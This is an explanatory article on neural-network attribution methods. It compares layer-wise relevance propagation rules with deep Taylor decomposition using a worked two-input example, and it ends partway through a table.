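# Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition: how their rules differ, and why a class with a negative logit can get an all-zero map

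## What a relevance map is and which score it explains

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) are related methods for explaining the output of a neural network. Both start from one output score, such as the score an image classifier gives to the class "cat". They pass this score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input (every pixel in an image) has a share of it. The shares show which parts of the input raised the score and which lowered it.

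*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP. Later that year, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) proposed DTD to give the propagation rules, which had been mostly heuristic, a theoretical basis. The rules of DTD closely resemble those of LRP, but when a class has a negative score, LRP can return a detailed map with positive and negative parts, while DTD returns zero for every input variable.

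### A small network and its scores

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. This function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer of a classifier normally has no ReLU, so the raw score it produces for each class, called the logit, can be negative.

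A network small enough to work through by hand will do as a running example. It has two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, two hidden neurons, two classes and no biases:

```
h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = ReLU(2 − 1)  = 1
h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 2·x2)    = ReLU(−1 + 4) = 3

class A = −h1 + 2·h2 = −1 + 6 =  5
class B =  2·h1 − h2 =  2 − 3 = −1
```

Classifiers that must choose one class out of several usually turn their logits into probabilities with the softmax function. It takes the exponential of each logit z and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

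p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

For logits of 5 and −1 this gives 99.75% for A and 0.25% for B. When several labels can be true at once, as in a photograph of a dog on a sofa, classifiers more often use the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which treats each logit separately. The sigmoid would give A 99.3% and B 26.9%, so the confidence that a logit of −1 represents depends on the function applied to it.

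### One map, one output

A relevance map explains a single output of a network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general set-up. A network has C outputs, the user picks one, and the attribution method assigns each input a number, called its relevance, for its contribution to that output. The relevances, arranged in the shape of the input, form the relevance map. Heatmaps usually show it in two colours, red for inputs that raise the chosen score and blue for inputs that lower it.

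Users often choose the correct class or the highest-scoring one, but they can choose any class. Bach and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and explained single images for several classes. For an image of a "2", the map for the class "6" has strongly positive relevance in the lower part of the digit and strongly negative relevance in the upper part, where a 2 has an arc and a 6 has none. The negative relevance outweighs the positive, and the score for "6" is negative. This map explains why the network did not classify the image as a 6.

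Such maps also have practical uses. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that predicts low strength for a concrete sample. The explanation attributes the prediction to low cement content and below-average age, partly offset by a large quantity of blast furnace slag. An engineer could use this to decide how to change the mixture. In medicine, an explanation of a low health score might point to a therapy.

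### Gradient and gradient×input

The simplest maps use the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the chosen score, one for each input. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes when that input changes a little. In the example both hidden neurons have positive totals, so the ReLUs make no difference near this input and the whole network collapses into two linear formulas:

```
class A = −4·x1 + 4.5·x2
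class B =  5·x1 − 3·x2
```

The gradient is therefore (−4, 4.5) for A and (5, −3) for B.

A gradient describes how the score would vary, not the score itself. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) illustrate the difference in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* with a network that detects cars. The gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, while a decomposition of the score shows what makes it a car.

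Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input turns the gradient into a decomposition. This method, gradient×input, began as a way to sharpen the maps, according to Ancona and colleagues. An input gets a large relevance if its value is large and the score is sensitive to it.

| Class | Logit | Gradient | Gradient×input | Sum of gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (−4, 4.5) | (−4, 9) | 5 |
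| B | −1 | (5, −3) | (5, −6) | −1 |

The second input raises A's score and lowers B's, and the first input does the opposite. The evidence for B totals 5, even though B's score is negative.

In both rows the relevances add up to the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that this holds for every ReLU network without biases. Multiplying all the inputs of such a network by a positive number k multiplies every neuron's value by k, including the output: f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives the sum of each input times its derivative on the left and f(x) on the right.

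This argument fails when the network has biases, because a bias does not grow with the input. The score then equals the sum of gradient×input plus a second sum, in which each bias is multiplied by the derivative of the score with respect to it. Suppose class B had an output bias of 3. Its logit would be 2, but its gradient×input would still be (5, −6), which sums to −1, and the bias would account for the other 3. In real networks the second sum is substantial. Srinivas and Fleuret also count the running averages in batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales a network's internal values) as biases, and they observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

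### Conservation and positivity

Two properties of relevance maps matter for everything that follows. Montavon and colleagues, in the paper on deep Taylor decomposition, define them for a function f and relevances R_p, with one R_p for each pixel p:

- A map is conservative if the relevances add up to the explained score, so that Σ R_p = f(x) for every input x.
- A map is positive if no relevance is below zero, so that R_p ≥ 0 for every pixel and every input.

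They call a map consistent if it satisfies both conservation and positivity. In the example, gradient×input satisfies conservation but violates positivity, because each of the two maps contains a negative number.

Researchers disagree about whether positivity is desirable. Bach and colleagues interpret negative relevance as evidence against the class. Positivity rules out such evidence, and the DTD paper describes it as an assumption that the model contains no contradictory evidence. Ancona and colleagues tested several methods on image and text classification but left out deep Taylor decomposition because, they said, this assumption did not hold for their tasks.

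Conservation is a weaker requirement than it looks. The DTD paper gives two deliberately silly methods that are both conservative and positive. The first spreads the score evenly over all the inputs, and the second gives everything to the first input. For class A these would produce (2.5, 2.5) and (5, 0), but neither map reflects how the network used x1 and x2. Adding up correctly is therefore only a first check, and a method's credibility depends on the rule it uses to share out the score.

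### What a score of zero means

If relevances add up to a score, their meaning depends on what a score of zero means. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier with a threshold at zero, so that f(x) > 0 means the class is present and f(x) < 0 means it is absent. If the output is a probability, they subtract 0.5 first. The classifier is most uncertain at a score of zero, and the relevances explain how far, and in which direction, the input has moved the score away from zero.

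This fits a sigmoid output well. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on gradient×input, notes that a sigmoid returns 0.5 exactly when its input is 0, so it explains the linear term before the sigmoid. With a sigmoid output, B's logit of −1 means "probably absent".

The convention has no basis with softmax, because a softmax classifier compares logits with each other, not with zero. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential in the formula by exp(c), which cancels. Adding 3 to both logits of the example gives 8 and 2, so class B now has a positive score, but the probabilities remain 99.75% and 0.25%. Subtracting 6 instead gives −1 and −7, so the winning class has a negative logit too.

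The offset can also vary with the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the input to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are "meaningless on their own". In the example network, adding 3·x1 to both logits changes A's logit to 8, with gradient×input (−1, 9), and B's to 2, with (8, −6). The old and new networks give identical probabilities for every possible input, so nobody could tell them apart by their predictions. Yet their maps differ, and class B's logit is negative in the old network and positive in the new one.

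*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies the idea to image classifiers. Such an alteration leaves the predictions unchanged but radically changes the heatmaps that Grad-CAM (a gradient-based method for image networks) computes from the logits. Heatmaps computed from the softmax outputs stay the same. According to the paper, the same considerations extend easily to LRP.

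A training loss computed from softmax probabilities does not tie the common offset to zero, and large offsets also occur in networks that have not been doctored. These offsets may be less arbitrary than the functions added to the doctored networks, since Srinivas and Fleuret remark that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks look structured and sensible, which they treat as a puzzle. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the raw logit of the word to be explained is around −100. A conservative method must then distribute −100 over the input words, although most of that number is an offset that has no effect on the prediction. The paper avoids the problem by first subtracting the average of all the logits, or by explaining the difference between two logits.

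The same caution applies to the handwritten "2" from earlier, where Bach and colleagues explained the layer just before the network's final softmax. The arc at the top of the 2 is convincing evidence against a 6, but we can conclude much less from the total falling below zero rather than merely below the score for "2".

The user therefore chooses both a class and which of its scores to explain. The choice of score can matter even when the candidates seem interchangeable. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares the logit, probability and log-probability of the same generated token (a word or a piece of one), ranking the prompt's tokens by their relevance to each score. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, is 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

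The last figure is a little odd, because at any one input the gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm times a positive number, so plain gradient×input would rank the tokens identically for both. Presumably the disagreement comes from a procedure that combines gradients from several inputs. The logit's ranking can differ from the other two even at a single input, because the gradient of the log-probability also contains the gradients of all the competing logits.

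Bach and colleagues start from the logit in their digit experiments, and it is also the simplest choice for the example network. For class B, gradient×input splits the logit of −1 into (5, −6). Deep Taylor decomposition, which assumes the score is never negative, returns (0, 0).

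## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its rules

A linear classifier is easy to explain because its score is a sum. If the score is w1·x1 + w2·x2, the first input contributed w1·x1 and the second w2·x2. Bach and colleagues started from this case. A deep network is not linear as a whole, but each neuron first adds up weighted inputs, so they applied the same reading to one layer at a time and chained the results.

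Methods for decomposing a classifier's score existed before LRP. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) list LRP alongside other such methods, including one from 2006 for additive classifiers and one from 2013 for hierarchical networks. Bach and colleagues generalised an existing exact decomposition for "bag of words" image classifiers, which describe an image by the local patterns that occur in it.

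### What a rule must satisfy

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, and any formula that satisfies them counts as an LRP rule. Relevance moves in messages. The message R(i←j) is the part of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i in the layer below. Two equations govern the messages:

```
R_j = Σ_i R(i←j)     a neuron passes on exactly the relevance it has
R_i = Σ_j R(i←j)     a neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives
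```

Together they ensure that the relevances in each layer add up to the score being explained. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws, under which the current entering an electrical junction equals the current leaving it.

These equations do not determine a single rule, and Bach and colleagues give an example of a bad rule that satisfies them. It shares relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the example network, the hidden neurons contribute −1 and 6 to class A's logit of 5, so this rule would assign them 0.71 and 4.29. These values sum to 5, but h1 gets positive relevance even though it lowered the score. In a linear classifier, such a rule gives every input's relevance the same sign as the prediction, which is rarely a realistic account of how the classifier works.

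They wanted signs to separate supporting from opposing evidence. They also suggested an ordering constraint: if a neuron has positive relevance and a positive total, a larger positive contribution should never get a smaller share than a smaller one. Many rules meet all these requirements, and they can produce very different maps.

### The backward pass

Whatever the rule, the procedure is the same:

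1. Run the network forwards and store the value a_i of every neuron.
2. Set the starting relevance. The chosen class gets its logit and every other output gets zero.
3. For each neuron j, compute what each neuron i below contributed to its total: z_ij = a_i·w_ij, where w_ij is the weight between them.
4. Split R_j into messages according to the rule.
5. Add up the messages that arrive at each neuron in the layer below.
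6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the relevance reaches the inputs.

The ReLU needs no step of its own because the relevance of a neuron's output passes unchanged to the total before the ReLU. LRP uses stored values and weights rather than derivatives, so it also works with activation functions that have no derivative. It is also fast. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues measured 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network. The rate was 5.8 for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path of inputs, and 2.4 for covering up parts of the image one after another.

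LRP-0 is the simplest rule. It shares relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

```
R(i←j) = z_ij / z_j · R_j,     where z_j = Σ_i z_ij + bias
```

For class A, with a starting relevance of 5, the pass goes as follows:

```
output A:  contributions −1 (h1) and 6 (h2), total 5, relevance 5
           R(h1) = −1/5 · 5 = −1
           R(h2) =  6/5 · 5 =  6

h1:        contributions 2 (x1) and −1 (x2), total 1, relevance −1
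           to x1:   2/1 · (−1) = −2
           to x2:  −1/1 · (−1) =  1

h2:        contributions −1 (x1) and 4 (x2), total 3, relevance 6
           to x1:  −1/3 · 6 = −2
           to x2:   4/3 · 6 =  8

R(x1) = −2 − 2 = −4
R(x2) =  1 + 8 =  9
```

The message of +1 from h1 to x2 is positive because x2 reduced h1, and h1 counts against class A. So x2 helped A through h1 as well.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient×input

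The result, (−4, 9), is exactly the gradient×input map for class A. This holds for every ReLU network without biases, and the proof is short. The claim is that every neuron i in every layer satisfies

R_i = a_i · ∂f/∂a_i

where f is the explained logit. At the output this is true by construction, because the starting relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for all neurons j in some layer, and consider the messages that they send down.

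If neuron j is active, the ReLU has not changed its total, so a_j = z_j. The message to neuron i is then

```
R(i←j) = (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j
       = (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · z_j · ∂f/∂a_j
       = a_i · w_ij · ∂f/∂a_j
```

and the denominator has cancelled. If neuron j is inactive, a_j = 0, so its relevance is zero and it sends nothing. (If z_j is exactly zero, the formula gives 0/0, which we read as zero.) The derivative agrees, because an inactive ReLU has a slope of zero. Adding up the messages therefore gives a_i times the sum of w_ij·∂f/∂a_j over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is ∂f/∂a_i. The claim then holds one layer further down, and so on to the inputs.

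*Not Just a Black Box* makes this argument for two successive layers, where the denominator of the middle layer cancels. Ancona and colleagues give a general proof by induction and credit Kindermans and colleagues (2016) with an earlier one. They show that LRP-0 is the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which each activation function g contributes the ratio g(z)/z instead of its slope g′(z). For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so LRP-0 equals the input multiplied by the ordinary gradient.

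For other activation functions they can differ a lot. With tanh the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, which is still sensible. The sigmoid returns 0.5 at zero, so its ratio grows without bound as z approaches zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that with sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU that is also above zero at z = 0), LRP concentrated relevance on a few inputs and failed to produce meaningful maps.

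The proof also shows that when LRP-0 is used in all the layers above a neuron, a small z_j causes only a numerical problem. Bach and colleagues warn that a small z_j can make messages arbitrarily large, a standard complaint about the rule. For example, a neuron with contributions of 100 and −99.9 has a total of 0.1, so LRP-0 multiplies its relevance by 1,000 for one input and by −999 for the other. But the neuron's own relevance also contains the factor 0.1, which cancels the division by 0.1. Computing gradient×input directly avoids the numerical problem.

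The more serious weakness is that noise in the gradient carries over to LRP-0. In deep networks, the gradient can change sharply even when the score barely changes. The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues illustrates this with a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, in which the gradient of VGG-16's "barbell" score changes much more quickly from frame to frame than the score itself. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore recommends LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the topmost layers of an image network.

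### What biases do to the total

The equality with gradient×input still holds with biases, provided that z_j in the denominator includes the bias, because the same terms cancel in the proof. Conservation fails, however, because the messages now add up to R_j·(1 − b_j/z_j), where b_j is the bias, and the rest stays with the bias.

In the earlier variant of class B, with an output bias of 3 and a logit of 2, the hidden neurons contribute 2 and −3 and receive the same amounts as relevance. The other 3 stays with the bias. Bach and colleagues write that this missing relevance can go back to the neurons below if necessary. Splitting it equally, which is an arbitrary choice, would give h1 and h2 an extra 1.5 each. The input relevances would then be (7.5, −5.5), which sum to the logit of 2.

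Leaving the bias out of the denominator is a much worse repair, though it looks simpler. The denominator becomes 2 − 3 = −1 while the relevance being shared is +2, so every sign flips. The hidden neurons get −4 and 6, and the inputs get (−10, 12) instead of (5, −6). The relevances add up exactly to the logit, but the map shows evidence for the class as evidence against it.

This matters in ordinary networks because batch normalisation usually becomes part of the biases. According to the chapter by Samek and colleagues, users typically merge batch normalisation layers into the neighbouring linear layer after training, so that LRP handles only linear layers, ReLUs and pooling. The merged layer's bias then includes the often large hidden biases that Srinivas and Fleuret observed.

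### LRP-ε

LRP-ε adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

```
R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j
```

The sign term gives ε the same sign as z_j, so adding it always moves the denominator away from zero. Compared with LRP-0, every message from neuron j is multiplied by |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε). A neuron therefore loses almost no relevance when |z_j| is large compared with ε, but most of it when |z_j| is small, either because its inputs are weak or because they cancel out. This makes the maps sparser and less noisy.

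With ε = 1, which is large for such a small network, the output for class A passes on 5/6 of its relevance, h1 passes on 1/2 and h2 passes on 3/4. The inputs get (−2.08, 5.42), which add up to 3.33, so the stabiliser has absorbed a third of the score. As ε grows, the stabiliser absorbs nearly everything, and as ε approaches zero, the rule returns to LRP-0 and so to gradient×input. If ε is large enough to reduce noise in a map, conservation and the equality with gradient×input hold only approximately.

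Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) compared several values of ε in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, using 5,000 images each from ImageNet (photographs of objects) and MIT Places (photographs of scenes). They replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how fast the class score fell. A faster fall means the map gave high relevance to pixels on which the score depended. Setting ε to 1 gave the best results on both datasets. With ε = 100, the results were sometimes worse than with 0.01 and sometimes slightly better, depending on how they treated the normalisation layers. These values can't be assumed to suit other networks, because the effect of ε depends on the size of the totals it is added to.

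### The αβ-rule

Bach and colleagues proposed a second way to avoid small denominators, which is to keep positive and negative contributions apart:

```
R(i←j) = ( α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺  −  β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_i z_ij⁻ ) · R_j,     α − β = 1
```

Here z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁻ is the same for negative contributions. Each denominator sums contributions of only one sign, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel there. If R_j is positive, the neurons with positive contributions together receive α·R_j, and those with negative contributions together receive −β·R_j. These shares sum to R_j, so the rule conserves relevance, except that a bias still receives a share of the positive or the negative part.

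The notation has changed since 2015. The original formula has a plus sign between the α and β terms and requires α + β = 1, so the setting now written α = 2, β = 1 would originally have been α = 2, β = −1. Bach and colleagues give the example α = β = ½, which is a little odd because for class A it would assign 2.5 to each hidden neuron, making h1 look like evidence for a class whose score it lowered. The later convention requires β to be zero or above, which excludes this setting.

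With α = 2 and β = 1, class A works out like this:

```
output A:  R(h1) = −1 · 5 = −5         R(h2) = 2 · 5 = 10
h1:        to x1:  2 · (−5) = −10      to x2:  −1 · (−5) = 5
h2:        to x1: −1 · 10   = −10      to x2:   2 · 10   = 20

R(x1) = −20                            R(x2) = 25
```

The LRP-0 map (−4, 9) and the αβ-rule map (−20, 25) both sum to 5, but the values in the second are much larger. Under LRP-0, the absolute relevances sum to 5 at the output, 7 in the hidden layer and 13 at the inputs. Under the αβ-rule, they sum to 5, 15 and 45. The αβ-rule multiplies this sum by α + β = 3 at each layer if every neuron has contributions of both signs and no messages cancel when they are added at a neuron. In real networks many messages do cancel, but the sum still tends to grow.

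Some of this growth doesn't show in a heatmap, because software often rescales the relevances before colouring them. But the αβ-rule also changes the balance between positive and negative evidence. The negative relevance of x1 is 44% as large as the positive relevance of x2 under LRP-0, and 80% as large under the αβ-rule.

This happens because the rule fixes in advance the total share of relevance that negative contributions receive, however small they are. At the output, h1 contributed −1 and h2 contributed 6, yet h1 received half as much relevance as h2. If h1's weight were −0.01 instead of −1, class A's logit would be 5.99, and h1 would still get −5.99. LRP-0 would give it −0.01. If the weight were zero, there would be no negative contributions, and the second fraction in the formula would be 0/0. Treating that fraction as zero would give h2 a relevance of 12 when the logit is 6, so software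 has to handle this case separately.

Samek and colleagues wrote in 2016 that α = 2, β = 1 produces "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" and works well for a wide range of networks. But in a pixel-replacement test published the same year by Binder and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, all three values of ε beat α = 2, β = 1 on both ImageNet and MIT Places, and α = 2, β = 1 beat α = 1, β = 0. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the area under the falling score curve was about 35 for ε = 0.01 and 54 for α = 2, β = 1, where lower is better. I would not treat this as a final ranking, since it rests on one kind of test and on older networks, but a sharp map clearly doesn't guarantee that the score depends on the pixels it highlights.

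Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative contributions and gives the z⁺-rule, which returns (0, 5) for class A. This is the only version of the αβ-rule that deep Taylor decomposition can justify.

### The γ-rule

Montavon and colleagues added the γ-rule in 2019. It favours positive contributions without fixing anybody's share in advance:

```
R(i←j) = a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_i a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) · R_j
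```

LRP-γ multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ, leaves the negative weights unchanged and then proceeds like LRP-0. It is identical to LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. With γ = 1, the hidden neurons of class A contribute −1 and 12 instead of −1 and 6, so they receive relevances of −0.45 and 5.45. The inputs receive (−1.39, 6.39).

For the neuron with contributions of 100 and −99.9, LRP-0 multiplies the relevance by 1,000 and −999. The γ-rule is meant to avoid such large multipliers. With γ = 1, the contributions become 200 and −99.9, and the multipliers are roughly 2 and −1. The αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 applies multipliers of 2 and −1 to every neuron with one supporting and one opposing input, but the γ-rule comes close to them only when the two contributions are nearly equal in size. When the opposing contribution is weak, the γ-rule assigns it only a small share.

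In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues describe the γ-rule as a smoothed version of the chain rule, biased towards positive values. They consider it particularly suitable for the lower convolutional layers, which respond to small patches of the image. In the chapter, Samek and colleagues say this is because it is hard in these layers to separate the positive and negative effects of single pixels, and more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels as a whole.

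The γ rule requires the user to choose γ, and a large value hides real evidence against the class. The rule boosts positive weights, which match positive contributions only if the inputs are not negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, but pixel values often are, so the first layer needs a different rule. The denominator is also safe only when the neuron's original total is positive, and a logit may not be.

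| Rule | Hidden relevances for class A | Input relevances | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (−1, 6) | (−4, 9) | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (−0.83, 5) | (−2.08, 5.42) | 3.33 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (−5, 10) | (−20, 25) | 5 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (−0.45, 5.45) | (−1.39, 6.39) | 5 |

All four rules assign positive relevance for class A to x2 and negative relevance to x1, but the size of the negative relevance varies by rule. Users often mix the rules by depth, with LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output and the γ-rule or αβ-rule in lower layers.

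### Layers that are not weighted sums

Image networks also contain pooling layers, which summarise a small region by a single number. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value, and the usual rule gives that value all the relevance. Bach and colleagues derive this rule as the limit of a family of averages in which each value counts in proportion to its p-th power. For values of 3 and 1, the larger one gets 75% of the relevance at p = 1, 90% at p = 2 and 99.6% at p = 5. As p grows, the average approaches the maximum and the larger value's share approaches 100%.

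Some layers multiply or divide neurons by each other, so there is no sum over which to split the relevance. Local renormalisation, common in older image networks, divides each neuron's value by a quantity that depends on its neighbours. Binder and colleagues approximate such a layer with a first-order Taylor expansion, so neighbours that suppressed a neuron can receive relevance of the opposite sign. Compared with passing the relevance straight through, the approximation clearly improved the pixel-replacement results for ε = 1 and ε = 0.01, but made little difference or slightly worsened them for the other settings.

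Multiplication raises a similar problem in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network for text and other sequences. An LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. One rule gives all the relevance to the signal, another splits it between the signal and the gate in proportion to their values, and a third splits it equally. All three conserve relevance. The chapter by Samek and colleagues reports that giving all the relevance to the signal clearly worked best in simulations and on real text with standard LSTMs, although other rules can work better on modified ones.

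## Deep Taylor decomposition and the root points behind its rules

Bach and colleagues set constraints for LRP that allow many rules, and chose among them largely by trying them out. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive the rules from a mathematical principle. They used the Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a chosen point with a linear formula. A linear formula is a sum with one term per input, so it splits a score among the inputs as a linear classifier does.

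### Expanding a score at a root point

A root point is an input x̃ at which the score is zero. The first-order Taylor expansion of a score f at a root point is

```
f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_p ∂f/∂x_p · (x_p − x̃_p) + ε     (derivatives at x̃)
     =   0   + Σ_p R_p                    + ε
```

The relevance R_p of an input is the difference between its value and its value at the root point, multiplied by the score's sensitivity to that input. The remainder ε collects the higher-order terms. Montavon and colleagues drop these terms because most of them involve several inputs and are hard to divide among those inputs.

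In the paper's illustration, the input is a photograph of a building among trees, and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Subtracting the root point from the input leaves only the building, so the trees and the sky get no relevance. A good root point removes what the network detected and otherwise stays close to the original, so the nearest root is an obvious candidate. Another advantage of the nearest root is that, for a smooth function, the gradient there points in the same direction as x − x̃, so no relevance is negative.

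The root point is the only free choice in this method, but the map depends heavily on it. Near the input (1, 2), class A of the example network equals −4·x1 + 4.5·x2. The expansion is exact at any root in this linear region, and the region contains many roots:

| How to reach the root | Root point | Relevances for class A |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | (1.55, 1.38) | (2.21, 2.79) |
| Change x2 only | (1, 0.89) | (0, 5) |
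| Shrink both inputs towards zero | just beside (0, 0) | (−4, 9) |

All three maps add up to 5, but they don't all give x1 relevance of the same sign. The last map is gradient×input. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues note that every ReLU network without biases has a root of this kind.

### Why the whole network is hard to expand

Finding the nearest root of the example network takes a line of algebra. For a large network it takes an iterative search that evaluates the network at every step, and the search can get stuck before it finds the nearest root.

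The search can also find a root that is useless. In the 2017 journal version of the DTD paper, Montavon and colleagues add that the nearest roots of large networks often look identical to the original image. Such a root is an adversarial example, an image with tiny changes that mislead the network. The difference x − x̃ is then a faint pattern of noise and doesn't show the object the method needs to pick out, such as a building.

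Even with a sensible root, the first-order terms may miss much of the score. Samek and colleagues explain in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that some neurons respond to a wide range of inputs and others to only a few, so the score mixes global and local effects. For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) equals 4 at x = 3. Its nearest root is x = 0, and just above that point only the first ReLU is active, so the slope is 1. The expansion gives x a relevance of 3 and misses the remaining 1, because the second ReLU is off at the root point.

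Expansions of a whole network can also jump. The 2017 tutorial uses the function max(x1, x2), built from ReLUs:

max(x1, x2) = 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5·ReLU(x2 − x1) + 0.5·ReLU(x1 + x2)

At (3.1, 3), expanding the whole function near the origin gives relevances of (3.1, 0). At (3, 3.1) it gives (0, 3.1), so a small change in the input moves all the relevance from the first coordinate to the second. Deep Taylor decomposition gives (1.6, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.6) for the same two points.

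### One neuron at a time

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding each neuron separately. A ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active, so the first-order expansion has no remainder if the root point lies on the edge of the active region. Such a point is easy to find.

Take an active neuron j with inputs x_i, weights w_ij and bias b_j, and suppose for now that its relevance equals its output, so that R_j = Σ x_i·w_ij + b_j. To find a root, start from the actual input and move along some direction v until the neuron's total reaches zero:

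```
x̃_i = x_i + t·v_i

0 = Σ_i (x_i + t·v_i)·w_ij + b_j
  = R_j + t · Σ_i v_i·w_ij

t = −R_j / Σ_i v_i·w_ij
```

The difference x_i − x̃_i is therefore v_i·R_j / Σ v_i·w_ij. Multiplying it by the neuron's slope, w_ij, gives the general rule:

```
R(i←j) = v_i·w_ij / Σ_i v_i·w_ij · R_j
```

An inactive neuron is already at a root. It has no relevance and passes nothing on.

The shares add up to 1 for every direction, so every rule of this form conserves relevance. The length of v cancels out. The bias affects how far away the root is, but it does not appear in the shares and receives no relevance. LRP-0, by contrast, loses relevance to the bias when the denominator includes it.

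### Four directions and their input domains

The allowed directions depend on the values the inputs can take. If the inputs are ReLU outputs, a root with a negative coordinate cannot occur. Montavon and colleagues therefore choose directions that reach a root inside the input domain. Neuron h2 of the example network, which has weights −1 and 2, inputs 1 and 2, and an output of 3, can illustrate each choice.

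When inputs can be any real number, the nearest root lies along the gradient, so v_i = w_ij. This gives the w²-rule, in which each input gets a fraction w_ij² / Σ w_ij² of the relevance. For h2, the root is (1.6, 0.8), and the relevance of 3 splits into 0.6 and 2.4.

*Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2016) describes the w²-rule as sensitivity multiplied by saliency, where the squared weights measure sensitivity and the neuron's activation measures saliency. But the saliency belongs to the neuron, not to its individual inputs, so an input of zero can get most of the relevance. If a neuron has weights 2 and 1 and inputs 0 and 2, the rule gives 80% of its relevance to the first input, which contributed nothing. The nearest root, (−0.8, 1.6), is also impossible if the inputs come from ReLUs, because ReLUs can't output negative values.

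Moving straight towards the origin means setting v_i = x_i. This gives the z-rule, which shares relevance in proportion to the signed contributions, like LRP-0 but without the bias in the denominator. For h2, the root is the origin, and the inputs get relevances of −1 and 4. Omitting a positive bias from the denominator can reverse every sign in a map, as it did for the variant of class B with a bias of 3. This can't happen when the bias is zero or negative, because the contributions to an active neuron must then add up to a positive number, but the z-rule can still produce negative relevances.

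For non-negative inputs, the z⁺-rule sets v_i = x_i where the weight is positive and v_i = 0 elsewhere. It shrinks the supporting inputs and leaves the opposing ones unchanged. For h2, x1 stays at 1 while x2 falls from 2 to 0.5, so x2 gets all the relevance. The root at (1, 0.5) is 1.5 away from the input, slightly further than the nearest root at 1.34. Montavon and colleagues accept the extra distance because the path always stays among non-negative values, so the rule needs no further search.

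Pixels usually have both a lowest value l_i and a highest value h_i, which confine an image to a box. The z^B-rule (B for box) moves inputs with positive weights towards their lowest value and inputs with negative weights towards their highest:

```
R(i←j) = (x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − h_i·w_ij⁻) / Σ_i (the same expression) · R_j
```

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. If both inputs of the example can range from 0 to 3, then v = (1 − 3, 2 − 0) = (−2, 2). The root is (2, 1), and h2 passes 1 to x1 and 2 to x2. x1 receives positive relevance even though it lowers h2, because the rule compares each input with the value in its range that would lower the neuron most, which for x1 is 3. Similarly, a black pixel can receive positive relevance where a white one would have suppressed the neuron.

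| Rule | Direction v_i | Input domain | Root for h2 | Share of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | w_ij | any real numbers | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 2.4) |
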